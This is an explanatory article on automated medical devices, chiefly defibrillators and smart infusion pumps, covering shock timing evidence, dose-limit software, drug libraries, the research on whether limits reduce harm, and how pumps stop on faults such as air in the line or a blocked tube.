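# Medical devices that stop automatically but leave treatment to a person

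## What the devices do, and what is left to a person

Some medical devices can stop a treatment on their own but need a person to start it. An infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a hospital patient's vein, halts the flow when it detects air in the tubing, and a nurse has to restart it. A public defibrillator typically reads the heart's rhythm, charges itself and delivers a shock only when someone presses a button. Other devices also give treatment on their own. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous rhythm and shocks the heart, and automatic insulin pumps adjust the dose from a sensor's readings while the wearer sleeps.

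### Cardiac arrest and the electric shock

In sudden cardiac arrest, the heart abruptly stops pumping blood. American ambulance crews treat about 83 people in every 100,000 for it each year outside hospitals, and roughly one in ten of them leaves hospital alive, according to the American Heart Association's *Part 9* (2025), the advanced life support chapter of the US resuscitation guidelines. Most of these arrests happen with no professional nearby, and 71% of adult cases occur in a home (American Heart Association, 2026). According to the association, bystanders gave cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR, chest compressions with or without rescue breaths) in only 42% of arrests in 2024 and used a public defibrillator in 13%. The person using a defibrillator may well be a relative or passer-by who has never touched one.

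A shock can correct only some of these arrests, chiefly those in ventricular fibrillation. In a normal beat, one electrical wave crosses the heart muscle and dies out when it meets tissue that has just fired. In ventricular fibrillation, waves keep circulating and re-exciting the muscle, which quivers and pumps no blood. The patient has only a few minutes. Researchers still argue about what sustains the waves. One theory is that many short-lived wavelets break up and spawn new ones, and the other is that a single stable circuit, the "mother rotor", drives the rest. *High Defibrillation Threshold* cites some evidence that both occur, at different stages. The other main shockable rhythm is rapid ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular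 Fibrillation Termination*, put the share of out-of-hospital arrests that start with a shockable rhythm at roughly 10% to 40%. The remaining patients have no electrical activity in the heart, or an orderly trace without a pulse, and a shock does not help them.

The shock works by exciting a large mass of heart muscle at once. Ahead of each circulating wave is a strip of muscle that has recovered and can fire again. *Optogenetic Termination of Cardiac Arrhythmia* favours the explanation that the shock fires this strip early, so the wave has no excitable muscle to spread into. The cellular details remain partly unknown. In *Wolf Creek XVIII Part 3*, Koster, Kudenchuk and colleagues (2026) write that modern machines send current one way through the chest and then reverse it, with the first phase stopping the fibrillation and the second keeping it from restarting. Only 4–10% of the current reaches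 the heart, and with this two-way pulse the electric field must exceed about 4 volts per centimetre even where it is weakest in the heart.

Electricity can also start fibrillation. The two physiologists who first defibrillated mammals, in 1899, found that small shocks set off fibrillation in dogs and larger ones reversed it. *How Hyperpolarization and the Recovery of Excitability Affect Propagation* explains that a moderate shock during a vulnerable part of the heartbeat can set up the circulating waves, while a stronger one does not. Shocking a heart that does not need it therefore carries some risk.

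Koster and colleagues estimate that present-day defibrillators end fibrillation within three shocks in 90–95% of patients, but this alone is not enough to save them. In Stieglis and colleagues' study, among patients whose arrest began before an ambulance crew arrived, only 28% had an organised rhythm five seconds after the first shock, and 60% had a flat line. CPR has to continue until the heart pumps by itself.

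The same study gives the best recent measure of the effect of delay. It covers 3,723 witnessed arrests in ventricular fibrillation in two Dutch regions between 2011 and 2019, with times that the researchers corrected using the defibrillators' recordings. The first shock ended the fibrillation in 93% of patients when it came within six minutes of the emergency call, and in 75% when it came after more than sixteen minutes. Each extra minute was associated with a 6% lower chance of leaving hospital alive, after adjustment for age, sex, early CPR, place and time of day. This reduction is relative, so it compounds. After ten extra minutes, the chance is 0.94 to the tenth power, or about 54%, of the original.

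Medical papers, including *Hands-On Defibrillation Skills of Pediatric Acute Care Providers*, often quote a steeper rule, that survival falls 7–10% per minute without CPR and 3–4% with it. If the rule counts percentage points, it is closer to the Dutch result than it looks, because about half of the Dutch patients survived, most had received early CPR, and 6% of 50 is 3 points. The Dutch study is observational, and patients whom rescuers reach late may differ in ways that the adjustment missed, but there is a plausible mechanism by which delay would lower survival. Fibrillation uses up the heart muscle's oxygen and energy, and the American Heart Association's *Part 7*, the basic life support chapter, advises CPR while a rescuer fetches the defibrillator partly because compressions help restore both.

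If the Dutch rate of decline in survival also applies to very short delays, hesitating for ten seconds before pressing the shock button lowers a patient's chance of survival by about 1%. Never pressing it removes nearly all of that chance.

### Infusion pumps and drugs that act in minutes

An infusion pump delivers fluids into a patient's body in a controlled manner, according to *What Is an Infusion Pump?*, a public guide from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and devices. The fluids include nutrients, antibiotics, insulin, chemotherapy drugs and painkillers. Many pumps sound an alarm when they detect air or a blockage in the tubing. FDA's *Infusion Pump Glossary* defines a "smart pump" as one with software that alerts the operator when a setting is outside limits the hospital has chosen. When a pump fails, the patient gets too much fluid, too little or none,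 and FDA's *Infusion Pumps* lists all three among the problems known to the agency.

How much it matters when an infusion pump stops depends on the drug, particularly its half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of it. An antibiotic with a half-life of hours can be interrupted briefly with little effect. Norepinephrine, which doctors use to maintain blood pressure in patients in shock, has a half-life of roughly two and a half minutes. Ten minutes after the pump stops, about one sixteenth of the original level remains, and the blood pressure of a patient who depended on it may have collapsed well before then.

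The opposite mistake can be as quick. Opioids can suppress breathing when they go in too fast. Concentrated potassium chloride can stop the heart, because potassium outside the heart's cells keeps them from resetting after they fire. (In the early 1970s Doug Zipes and colleagues ended fibrillation in dogs' hearts by injecting potassium into the coronary arteries, probably through this very effect.)

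### Four steps and five arrangements

Every device in this field involves four steps. The device senses something, such as the heart's electrical signal or the pressure in a tube. It decides what to do by using software to compare the signal with a rule. It acts by delivering a shock or a dose, or by stopping a motor. The fourth step is whatever a person must or may do to make the treatment happen or to prevent it. This step can come at different points. A nurse sets the dose before the pump checks anything, a bystander presses the shock button between the decision and the shock, and a nurse restarts a stopped pump after the device has acted.

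| Arrangement | Example | What the device does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device refuses an instruction | Smart pump with a hard limit (a dose limit that the user cannot override) | Checks the programmed dose against the drug library, the hospital's stored list of drugs and limits, and will not run a dose beyond the limit | Enters the dose, and has to change it or leave the library to go on |
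| The device stops a treatment | Infusion pump that detects air in the tubing | Halts the flow and sounds an alarm | Clears the fault and restarts the drug |
| The device advises and a person acts | Semi-automatic defibrillator | Analyses the rhythm, charges and gives shock advice | Attaches the pads and presses the button |
| The device acts and a person can stop it | Wearable defibrillator | Detects a dangerous rhythm, warns, then shocks | If conscious, holds off the shock by pressing buttons |
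| The device acts alone | Implanted defibrillator | Detects the rhythm, then paces the heart rapidly or shocks it | Nothing at the time; a doctor chooses the settings beforehand |

Automatic insulin pumps belong with the wearable defibrillator, since the wearer can suspend delivery. The fully automatic external defibrillator is harder to classify. A rescuer has to fetch it and attach its pads, but it then warns those nearby and delivers a shock without anyone pressing a button, so it is close to the implanted device.

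Terms for defibrillators vary between sources. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* reserves "automatic" for machines that shock without an operator and "automated" for those that only advise. FDA calls the two kinds "fully automated" and "semi-automated" in its 2015 Federal Register order on automated external defibrillators (AEDs). In ordinary use "AED" covers both, so a buyer cannot tell from the name alone whether the machine has a shock button.

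The button can also suggest more human judgement than is involved. While FDA was preparing that order, one commenter objected to the word "diagnose", arguing that an AED merely senses shockable rhythms. FDA disagreed, on the grounds that a machine that interprets a heart trace to assess whether to deliver a shock is performing a diagnostic function. (The regulation uses the words "analyzes" and "interprets".) A lay rescuer with a semi-automatic machine usually sees no heart trace and could not read one. The device makes the medical decision, and the rescuer makes sure that nobody is touching the patient and then presses the button.

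### Two kinds of error

Any device that decides whether to treat can treat a patient who does not need it or fail to treat one who does. For defibrillators, engineers measure these errors with two fractions:

- Sensitivity is the number of shockable rhythms that the device identifies as shockable, divided by all the shockable rhythms it analyses.
- Specificity is the number of non-shockable rhythms that the device leaves alone, divided by all the non-shockable rhythms it analyses.

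Suppose rescuers attach a defibrillator with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% to 1,000 people, 200 of whom have a shockable rhythm. The device misses 20 of the 200 and wrongly advises a shock for 40 of the other 800. It wrongly advises twice as many shocks as it misses, even though its specificity is higher than its sensitivity, because four times as many people have a rhythm that needs no shock.

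The imbalance is far greater for a device that monitors one person for years. If an implanted defibrillator checked the rhythm once a minute and each check had a specificity of 99.9%, it would raise a false alarm more than once a day. Partly for this reason, real devices look for a pattern that persists. Loosening the rule raises sensitivity but usually lowers specificity, so a designer has to decide whether a missed detection or a false alarm is worse.

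Failing to give a needed defibrillator shock is usually fatal. The harm from an unneeded shock depends on the patient's condition. In someone who is unconscious and has no pulse, it takes seconds away from CPR and probably does little other harm. In a conscious person, it is painful and can, on rare occasions, cause fibrillation.

An infusion pump stops automatically when it detects a fault, so a false alarm withholds treatment from a patient who needs it, and a missed fault lets a harmful infusion continue. A needless stop may be trivial with an antibiotic but deadly with norepinephrine. Stopping is a safe default only if the patient can do without the treatment until somebody answers the alarm.

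### How devices reach the American market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by the controls it considers necessary. Class III, the strictest, includes devices that support or sustain life or that pose a potential, unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

Most of the devices in this account reached the US market through either 510(k) clearance or a stricter approval process. Under 510(k), named after a section of the device law, the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device that does not itself need the stricter approval. Makers may still submit clinical evidence, as they did for new defibrillator waveforms. External infusion pumps have come to market through 510(k) clearance, and FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) replaced 1993 guidance on 510(k) submissions for them.

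For premarket approval, the maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective. The application must describe how and where the company makes the product, whereas FDA does not generally inspect a factory before granting 510(k) clearance. An approved device needs a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, while a 510(k) device needs a new submission only when a change could significantly affect them. Implanted defibrillators go through premarket approval, and FDA's 2015 order extended the requirement to AEDs.

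Recalls include corrections as well as removals, so a software update can count as one. FDA's *White Paper* (2010) on infusion pumps reported 87 pump recalls from 2005 through 2009, and the Federal Register order reported more than 40 AED recalls in the four years to early 2015, affecting over 2 million machines. These counts are a poor measure of how often a device fails in use, because one faulty component can trigger the recall of every unit that contains it.

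Adverse event reports are even weaker evidence. A manufacturer must file one when its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and after certain malfunctions. Two commenters on the AED order said that most AED reports came from failed self-tests on machines that nobody was using. FDA correctly replied that some of those failures would have left the machine useless in an emergency, but it also accepted that events go unreported and that it typically does not know how many devices are in circulation. The reports can therefore reveal that a fault exists, but not how often it occurs.

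## Dose limits in infusion pumps

In many infusion accidents, someone enters a wrong number and the pump delivers it accurately. In an example from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (2003), the order for nitroglycerin, a drug that widens blood vessels, was in micrograms per minute. Somebody programmed micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the pump delivered 60 times the intended dose. With heparin, which slows clotting, one wrong entry can make the pump empty a 24-hour bag in an hour.

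The earliest pumps accepted only a flow rate in millilitres per hour, according to *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*. Later models calculated the flow rate from a dose but had nothing to compare the dose with. Manufacturers began adding drug libraries and dose limits at the end of the 20th century.

### Programming a pump step by step

The details differ between brands, but a nurse who uses the drug library typically works through six steps:

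1. The nurse hangs the bag, runs its tubing through the pump and selects a care area, such as adult intensive care or the neonatal unit. A hospital can store different limits for the same drug in each area.
2. The nurse picks the drug and its concentration from the library.
3. If the dose depends on body weight, the nurse enters the patient's weight.
4. The nurse enters the dose, and the pump works out the flow rate by dividing the dose by the concentration.
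5. The pump compares the dose with the stored limits.
6. The nurse checks the screen and presses start.

Limits can be upper or lower, since too little of a drug can also do harm. When an entry crosses a soft limit, the pump warns the nurse, who can confirm the dose and proceed. At a hard limit, a nurse who is sure of the dose can still give it by programming a "basic infusion" outside the drug library, where the dose limits do not apply, according to *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals.

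The following numbers are illustrative. A doctor orders heparin at 18 units per kilogram per hour for a 70 kg patient, or 1,260 units an hour. The bag contains 100 units per millilitre, so the pump should run at 12.6 ml an hour. The hospital has set a soft limit of 30 units per kilogram per hour and a hard limit of 40.

| What the nurse enters | What the pump does | Heparin the patient would get |
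|---|---|---|
| 18 units/kg/h, as ordered | Runs when the nurse presses start | 1,260 units/h |
| 28 instead of 18 | Runs without a warning | 1,960 units/h |
| 36 instead of 18 | Warns, then runs if the nurse confirms | 2,520 units/h |
| 180 instead of 18 | Refuses | None, unless the nurse leaves the library |
| 18, but with the weight in pounds (154) | Runs without a warning | 2,772 units/h |
| 18, but with the concentration as 10 units/ml | Runs without a warning | 12,600 units/h |

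The hard limit catches the tenfold slip. The soft limit misses the entry of 28, which gives the patient 56% too much heparin. In the last two cases the dose on the screen is correct, but the patient still gets an overdose because the pump multiplies by the wrong weight or divides by the wrong concentration. The library normally fixes the concentration, but some entries let the nurse type it in. *Smart pump custom concentrations without hard "low concentration" alerts* (2018) covers this hazard. It was published by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit that collects reports of drug errors. The Joint Commission advises hospitals to restrict these entries and, where they are unavoidable, to set a hard limit at least on low concentrations.

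The pump also has no information about the patient beyond what the nurse has entered. If the patient has started to bleed, 18 units/kg/h may be dangerous, but it is within the limits and the pump will run it. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* points out that the limit software cannot detect that a nurse has the wrong patient, drug, order or time. (A few pumps do respond to the patient's breathing or blood sugar, which a later section covers.)

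### Who sets the limits

Because each hospital chooses its own limits, a pump may block a dose in one hospital and allow it in another. ISMP's *Guidelines for Optimizing Safe Implementation and Use of Smart Infusion Pumps* (2020) is the standard American reference on setting these limits. According to the summary in NursingCenter's *Medication Safety* (2022), the guidelines ask each hospital to form a team from several professions to build and test the drug library. A second person should independently check every entry, and the team should update the library at least quarterly. ISMP's *Safety considerations for challenges when using smart infusion pumps* (2022) lists out-of-date libraries and missing dose limits among the causes of error.

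A dose limit is easy to choose for a drug with a narrow range of doses but hard to choose for one that staff adjust continually, such as norepinephrine. Suppose that doctors in an intensive care unit use anything from 0.05 to 1 microgram per kilogram per minute, depending on the patient's blood pressure. If someone enters 0.5 instead of 0.05, the mistaken dose is one that a sicker patient might ordinarily receive. Any fixed limit that stopped this error would also block legitimate treatment. *Safe Use of Smart Pumps*, from Hospital Prescriber's Letter, advises that the limits for such drugs cover the whole range over which staff may need to adjust the dose.

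A team can test its dose limits before patients depend on them. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes such a test for a neonatal intensive care unit. Researchers reviewed the unit's 601 reported medication errors from 2018 and 2019 and found 21 that involved a wrong infusion rate. From these they built test cases, such as rates two, five and ten times too high and mix-ups between two drugs' rates, and programmed them into pumps for two imaginary babies weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg. This method shows which mistakes a limit would catch, though wrong rates made up only 3.5% of the unit's reported errors.

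### Do limits catch wrong entries?

The best evidence that hard limits work as intended comes from a simulation. In *The impact of traditional and smart pump infusion technology* (Trbovich, Pinkney and colleagues, 2010), nurses gave intravenous drugs in a mock hospital ward using a traditional pump, a smart pump and a smart pump with a barcode reader, and the researchers planted errors for them to find. Nurses corrected doses beyond a hard limit 75% of the time with the smart pump and 79% with the barcode pump, compared with 38% with the traditional pump. The type of pump made no difference when the dose crossed only a soft limit. It also made no difference to wrong-drug errors, of which nurses corrected 60%.

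A simulation only shows how nurses respond to errors that researchers chose, but the difference between soft and hard limits is striking. Every nurse who ignored a soft warning had seen it on the screen and could have stopped. A warning that the user can dismiss with a button may add very little protection.

In *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (2017), Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues studied a group of five hospitals that added upper hard limits for vasopressors, the family of blood-pressure drugs that includes norepinephrine. They compared 19,377 entries from before the change with 46,303 from after it. Before the change, they counted 23.0% of alerts as effective, meaning that the alert prevented an error, so users apparently went ahead after about three in four. Afterwards, 37.3% were effective. Alerts fell slightly, from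 4.7% to 4.0% of entries. These figures imply that effective alerts rose from about 11 to about 15 per 1,000 entries.

Doses that set off an alert also exceeded the soft limit by less once hard limits were in place, by 95% on average compared with 188% before. The spread around both averages was larger than the average, so much of the difference probably comes from a small number of very large entries, which a hard limit should remove.

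Part of this improvement is automatic, however, because users cannot override a hard limit, so adding one is bound to raise the share of alerts that change the dose. The measure also does not distinguish typing errors from high doses that a doctor intended, and blocking an intended dose prevents no error. For the same reason, a high override rate does not prove that nurses are careless. If the soft limit is 30 and the doctor has good reason to order 32, the nurse should override the warning. Override rates are most useful as a sign that someone should review the limit.

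### Do limits reduce harm?

Rothschild and colleagues' 2005 controlled trial is the most direct test of dose limits so far, and it found no benefit. It covered 744 admissions to cardiac surgery units and compared periods when the smart pumps' dose-checking software was on with periods when it was off. Serious medication errors occurred at a rate of 2.41 per 100 patient-pump-days with the software on and 2.03 with it off, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.124). There were 11 errors that injured patients with the software on and 14 with it off, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Nurses also bypassed the drug library about a quarter of the time, so stricter use might have given a better result.

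In *Programmable Infusion Pumps in ICUs*, Nuckols, Bower and colleagues (2007) suggest a more basic reason to expect little from dose limits. They reviewed the records of 4,604 critically ill adults at two hospitals, before and after the hospitals replaced conventional pumps with smart ones, and identified 100 preventable injuries from intravenous drugs. Only 4 involved an error that the pumps' safety features could have addressed. Overdoses played a part in 29%, failure to monitor the patient in 37%, and failure to act once a problem appeared in 45%, with some cases in more than one category. Most of the harm came from staff missing or not acting on a change in the patient, which a check on the programmed dose cannot detect.

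An earlier survey of one hospital had similar findings. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* reports that Husch and colleagues found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong drugs among the infusions running on conventional pumps, and judged that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors.

Smart pumps have since spread, and errors remain common. In *The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps*, Schnock and colleagues (2017) had observers at 10 US hospitals with smart pumps compare 1,164 drug administrations in 478 patients with what should have been running. They found at least one error in 699 administrations (60%), including faulty labels and other breaches of hospital policy. Only four errors were classed as requiring extra monitoring or an intervention to prevent harm,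 and one was classed as temporary harm. All ten hospitals had smart pumps, so the study cannot show how many errors there would have been without them.

Potentially harmful errors are also hard to reduce. *A multi-hospital before–after observational study using a point-prevalence approach* (Schnock, Dykes and colleagues, 2018) reports that errors fell overall after a package of safety measures for infusions was introduced, but potentially harmful errors did not.

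Literature reviews can give a more favourable impression. *Systemic Defenses to Prevent Intravenous Medication Errors in Hospitals* counted 46 studies of ways to prevent these errors, of which 11 were on smart pumps, more than on any other defence. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* cites a two-year study in adult intensive care that credited the pumps with preventing 1,136 errors. Such totals are accurate only if every entry a nurse corrected after an alert was a mistake that nobody would otherwise have noticed. The same review cites Prewitt and colleagues, who saw substantially fewer adverse events after a change to smart pumps for painkillers that patients give themselves. This is evidence on harm, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the pumps from the effects of other changes at the same time.

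On balance, hard limits catch grossly wrong entries, but research has not yet shown that they reduce injuries. Tenfold overdoses are rare, so a limit that stopped every one of them might save a patient's life and still hardly change the total number of injuries in a study of a few hundred or a few thousand patients.

### Getting round the library

Dose limits don't apply when a nurse programs an infusion outside the library. Nurses sometimes do this because they are in a hurry, but often because the library has shortcomings. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports that nurses ran 11–16% of infusions in basic mode, which bypasses the library, even though they used the library more than staff in earlier studies had. The researchers learned from the nurses that the library included only a few of the many intravenous fluids the unit used, and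 the unit began adding more.

Bypassing the library is risky even when the drug is harmless, because a nurse who is used to running fluids in basic mode can do the same with heparin. The Joint Commission's alert opens with a similar case, in which a busy clinician enters a wrong flow rate outside the library and seriously injures a patient. According to the alert, bypassing the pump or the library made up about 10% of the errors and policy violations in the ten hospitals Schnock and colleagues studied.

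Hospitals have a few ways to respond:

- They can buy pumps that open in the library by default and make it obvious when an infusion is running outside it.
- They can add the missing drugs and fluids, and ask staff to report whatever drove them to a workaround.
- They can review the pumps' own logs. Berndt and Steinheiser (2021) describe committees that go through overrides, infusions run without the library, and "good catches", where a nurse corrected the dose after an alert.

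ISMP's guidelines set a target of giving at least 95% of intravenous infusions through smart pumps, and its list of priority practices sets the same target for infusions given with the dose-limit software in use. According to NursingCenter's (2024) summary, the list also recommends that hospitals calculate their compliance every month. The Joint Commission calls use of the software expected practice but does not require it for accreditation.

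### Orders sent straight to the pump

In a newer approach, called interoperability, the hospital links its pumps to the electronic health record so that nurses don't have to type the dose. A doctor enters the order and a pharmacist verifies it. At the bedside, the nurse typically scans barcodes on the patient's wristband, the bag and the pump. The record system then sends the drug, concentration, dose and patient's weight to the pump, which checks them against the library as usual. The nurse reviews the settings and presses start.

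Linking the pumps to the doctor's electronic orders removes typing errors such as 28 for 18, which no sensible limit would catch. VanHorn, in *Smart Pump Interoperability in a Pediatric Hospital* (2024), gives this gap as a reason for linking them. But if the doctor has ordered 28 by mistake, the pump will receive 28, and the nurse's review is one of the last chances to notice. The nurse now checks a number the system has filled in, and people may check a number less carefully when they did not enter it themselves.

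ECRI, a US safety organisation, estimated in 2013 that dose limits alone could have prevented 28% of the infusion problems it analysed, and that dose limits combined with links to patient records could have prevented 75%. About 88% of US hospitals had smart pumps in 2020, but only 9–15% had linked them to patient records, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Smart Infusion Pump Interoperability* (Borrelli, Lucaci and colleagues, 2025). Berndt and Steinheiser mention cost, the small choice of compatible pumps and the need for reliable wireless coverage as obstacles to linking.

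Borrelli and colleagues searched for studies that measured errors before and after hospitals linked their pumps, and found only three. The reductions ranged from 21.2% to 90.5%, largely because the studies counted different things:

- At three San Diego hospitals, errors fell from 41 to 32 per 100 infusions. In their own paper, Skog, Rafie and colleagues, in *The Impact of Smart Pump Interoperability on Errors in Intravenous Infusion Administrations*, put the reduction at 16%.
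- At two children's hospitals in Louisville, errors fell from 27 to 18 per 100,000 infusions. The rate is more than a thousand times lower than in San Diego, presumably because a retrospective study finds only the errors that somebody recorded.
- In an Australian intensive care unit, the share of infusions with an unintended discrepancy fell from 20.9% to 2.0%. The discrepancies included wrong start and end times, many of which would not matter to the patient.

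None of the three studies measured injuries from drugs. The review's six authors all work for Becton Dickinson, which makes infusion pumps. The direction of the effect is plausible and consistent, but its size is very uncertain.

The largest recent study also measured alerts rather than injuries. Afaq, Colunga and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of smart infusion pumps with electronic medical records*, analysed pump data from six Texas hospitals between January 2021 and August 2024. The hospitals had their pumps linked to the records from late 2022. After the change, the rate of hard-limit alerts fell by 50.3% and the rate of soft-limit alerts by 30.4%. The drop in hard-limit alerts very likely means that nurses made fewer gross slips at the keypad. Nurses used the library for 96.1% of infusions after the change, but they let the record system fill in the dose for only 53.4%, far below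 ISMP's target of 95%, and still typed it in for the rest.

### The argument over hard limits

If nurses dismiss most soft warnings, that is a reason to add hard limits, which they cannot dismiss. The main objection is that a hard limit set too low for a rare patient can make an overdose more likely. Someone in severe shock may need more norepinephrine than the drug library allows. The pump refuses the dose, and the nurse has to leave the library during an emergency. The infusion then runs with no limits, so the pump will not catch a later typing error. Hospital Prescriber's Letter warns that hospitals may need to revise limits that push staff into dangerous workarounds.

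The other objection to hard limits is that staff face too many alerts and stop paying attention to them. This is a better argument against tight soft limits than against hard ones. A hard limit set far above any normal dose triggers no alert until somebody makes a large mistake or treats an exceptional patient, and in the hospitals Vadiei and colleagues studied, the alert rate fell after hard limits were introduced. The Joint Commission treats frequent alerts as a reason to re-examine the limits.

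The reply to the first objection is to set the hard limit beyond any dose that a doctor would plausibly order and use a soft limit for the range below it. ISMP tends to favour wide use of hard limits. *New Guidelines Shore Up Smart Infusion Pump Safety*, in U.S. Pharmacist, reports that ISMP's guidelines for surgery and other procedures call for upper and lower hard limits on dose, concentration, rate and bolus (a quick extra dose) for each group of patients. NursingCenter's summary of the 2020 general guidelines, which remain the current edition, gives no rule for which limits should be hard. ISMP's list of priority practices, as worded in *Three New Best Practices in the 2024-2025 Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices*, told hospitals to run all drug and fluid infusions through the limit software, unless the rate is too fast for the pump, and to link the pumps to patient records. The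 2026 edition of ISMP's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* still covers infusion errors.

Pump makers have a financial interest in some of this advice. Five of them paid for the 2018 meeting behind the general guidelines, according to MLO's *Revised guidelines for smart infusion pump safety released*, and linked pumps cost more. Makers have less to gain from hard limits, which a hospital that already owns smart pumps can add for little more than staff time.

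A hard limit is more useful for some drugs than for others. Nobody needs heparin at 180 units/kg/h, so a hospital can block that dose with almost no risk, and could reasonably do so without waiting for a trial. For norepinephrine, the limit has to be so high that most errors fall below it, and a nurse who watches the blood pressure after each change will probably catch more errors than the pump's limit does.

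## Infusion pumps that stop on a fault

Dose limits act before an infusion starts. Once the drug is running, the pump also checks the tubing, its battery and its own software, and stops the flow when it finds certain faults.

The main international standard for these stops is IEC 60601-2-24, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Standards Malaysia's *Medical Electrical Equipment* (2007) reproduces the first edition, from 1998. The second edition, IEC (2012), also covers pumps that deliver liquid food into the gut. Lam's *Differences Between IEC 60601-2-24 Edition 1.0 and 2.0* compares the two editions clause by clause.

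### Six faults that halt a pump

Sensors and limits differ between models, but most hospital pumps respond to the same faults in much the same way.

| Fault | What the pump senses | When it acts | What it does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air in the line | A bubble passing a sensor beside the tubing | One bubble, or a running total of small ones, exceeds a limit | Stops and sounds an alarm | Removes the air, resets the alarm and restarts |
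| Blocked line | Pressure in the tubing | Pressure passes a set threshold | Stops and sounds an alarm | Finds the kink, closed clamp or clot, relieves the pressure and restarts |
| Open door or loose tubing | A switch or sensor at the door or tubing holder | At once | Stops and sounds an alarm; many models also clamp the tubing | Refits the tubing, closes the door and restarts |
| Empty container | The volume delivered so far, or air arriving from the bag | The programmed volume has run in, or air reaches the sensor | Sounds an alarm and either slows to a trickle or stops | Hangs a new bag, enters its volume and restarts |
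| Low battery | Battery charge or voltage | About 30 minutes before the battery runs out | Warns and keeps running, then stops with a louder or more urgent alarm | Plugs the pump in, and restarts it if it has stopped |
| Internal error | The pump's tests of its own hardware and software | A test fails | Stops and sounds an alarm | Usually moves the infusion to another pump and programs it again |

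Air sensors typically send ultrasound across the tubing, since liquid carries it well and air does not. According to the notes to the 1998 standard, 1 mL of air within 15 minutes is harmless, and bubbles smaller than 50 microlitres do not count towards the total. In tubing 3 mm wide, 1 mL of air forms a bubble about 14 cm long, and 50 microlitres forms one about 7 mm long. That allowance seems reasonable for most adults, but the same amount of air is more dangerous in a newborn, or in a patient with a hole between the two sides of the heart, through which air can reach the arteries of the brain.

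The pump has to react before an air bubble reaches the vein. According to Lam, the limit in the 2012 edition is the time air would take to travel from the sensor to the vein at the pump's fastest rate. With 15 mL of tubing between the sensor and the vein and a top rate of 999 mL/h, that is 54 seconds.

Both editions also require more than one button press to restart a pump after an air alarm. On the Alaris, a widely used American pump made by BD (Becton Dickinson), the nurse removes the air, presses one key to reset the alarm and another to restart the infusion, according to LSUHSC's *Alaris® Pump module*, a training course from Louisiana State University. The second key makes it a little harder to clear the alarm by reflex and send the bubble toward the patient.

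Real but harmless bubbles set off many air alarms. BD's *Air-in-line alarms* tells nurses to fill the tubing slowly and not to stretch it when they load it into the pump. If hasty filling leaves a bubble, the alarm is accurate, but the patient goes without the drug until someone clears it.

A flat battery is the most predictable of the six faults. Under the 1998 edition, a battery-powered pump must warn the user 30 minutes before it stops, then sound an alarm and stop at least three minutes before the battery runs out, so that the alarm can keep sounding. The 2012 edition keeps the 30-minute warning and requires the pump to stop and sound a high-priority alarm for at least three minutes if mains and battery both fail.

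Internal errors are harder to anticipate. FDA's 2014 guidance for pump makers lists typical self-tests, including checks for a stuck key, a dead speaker and corrupted memory. Working software also resets a "watchdog" timer at regular intervals, and if the software freezes, the timer runs out and sets off an alarm. A nurse can rarely repair such a fault at the bedside, so the patient goes without the drug until someone finds and programs another pump.

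### Slowing to a trickle

A needle in a vein tends to clot when nothing flows through it, and a nurse then has to find another vein. To prevent this, many pumps slow to a "keep-open rate" (also called keep-vein-open, or KVO), often around 1 mL/h, instead of stopping completely when the programmed volume has run in. This works only if some fluid remains, so nurses commonly program slightly less than the bag holds.

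The trickle keeps the vein accessible but does little to maintain treatment. For example, a pump delivering norepinephrine at 10 mL/h might drop to 1 mL/h when the programmed volume ends. Because the drug has a half-life of two and a half minutes, its level would fall to about 16% of the original within ten minutes, compared with about 6% after a complete stop. Neither level is likely to maintain the blood pressure of a patient who depends on the drug.

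At very low infusion rates, the keep-open flow can deliver too much drug. If a premature baby is receiving a drug at 0.5 mL/h, a keep-open rate of 1 mL/h doubles the dose, so the pump should use whichever rate is lower. The standard requires makers to state the keep-open rate and when it starts.

The standard also permits the keep-open rate in response to overinfusion, when a fault makes the pump deliver too fast. The pump must sound an alarm and either stop or slow to that rate or less. Continuing at the keep-open rate would not help when the line is blocked, and it would be dangerous when the line contains air.

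### How long a blockage goes unnoticed

When a line blocks, the pump keeps pushing fluid into tubing that has no outlet. The tubing swells, the pressure rises, and the alarm sounds when the pressure reaches the threshold. The delay depends mainly on how much fluid the system takes up before that point and how fast the pump is running:

time to alarm = volume taken up ÷ flow rate

The following figures are illustrative and assume that the tubing takes up 0.5 mL before the alarm.

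| Flow rate | Time from blockage to alarm | Stored fluid as a share of the hourly dose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mL/h | 18 seconds | 0.5% |
| 10 mL/h | 3 minutes | 5% |
| 5 mL/h | 6 minutes | 10% |
| 1 mL/h | 30 minutes | 50% |

The delay in the alarm hardly matters at 100 mL/h, but at 1 mL/h a patient on norepinephrine would go without the drug for twelve half-lives before anyone heard an alarm, and almost none would remain in the blood.

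If the nurse straightens the kinked tube without first relieving the pressure, the swollen tubing pushes up to 0.5 mL of stored fluid into the vein within seconds. At 1 mL/h, that is half an hour's dose. A patient whose blood pressure has just collapsed for lack of the drug may then get far too much of it.

The nurse can avoid the surge by closing a clamp near the patient and letting the pressure out elsewhere before reopening the line. Some pumps automatically relieve part of the pressure, usually by running the motor briefly backwards. The standard requires makers to publish the longest time to alarm and the size of the surge. The 2012 edition also requires testers to measure the surge with this feature switched off, if the user can disable it.

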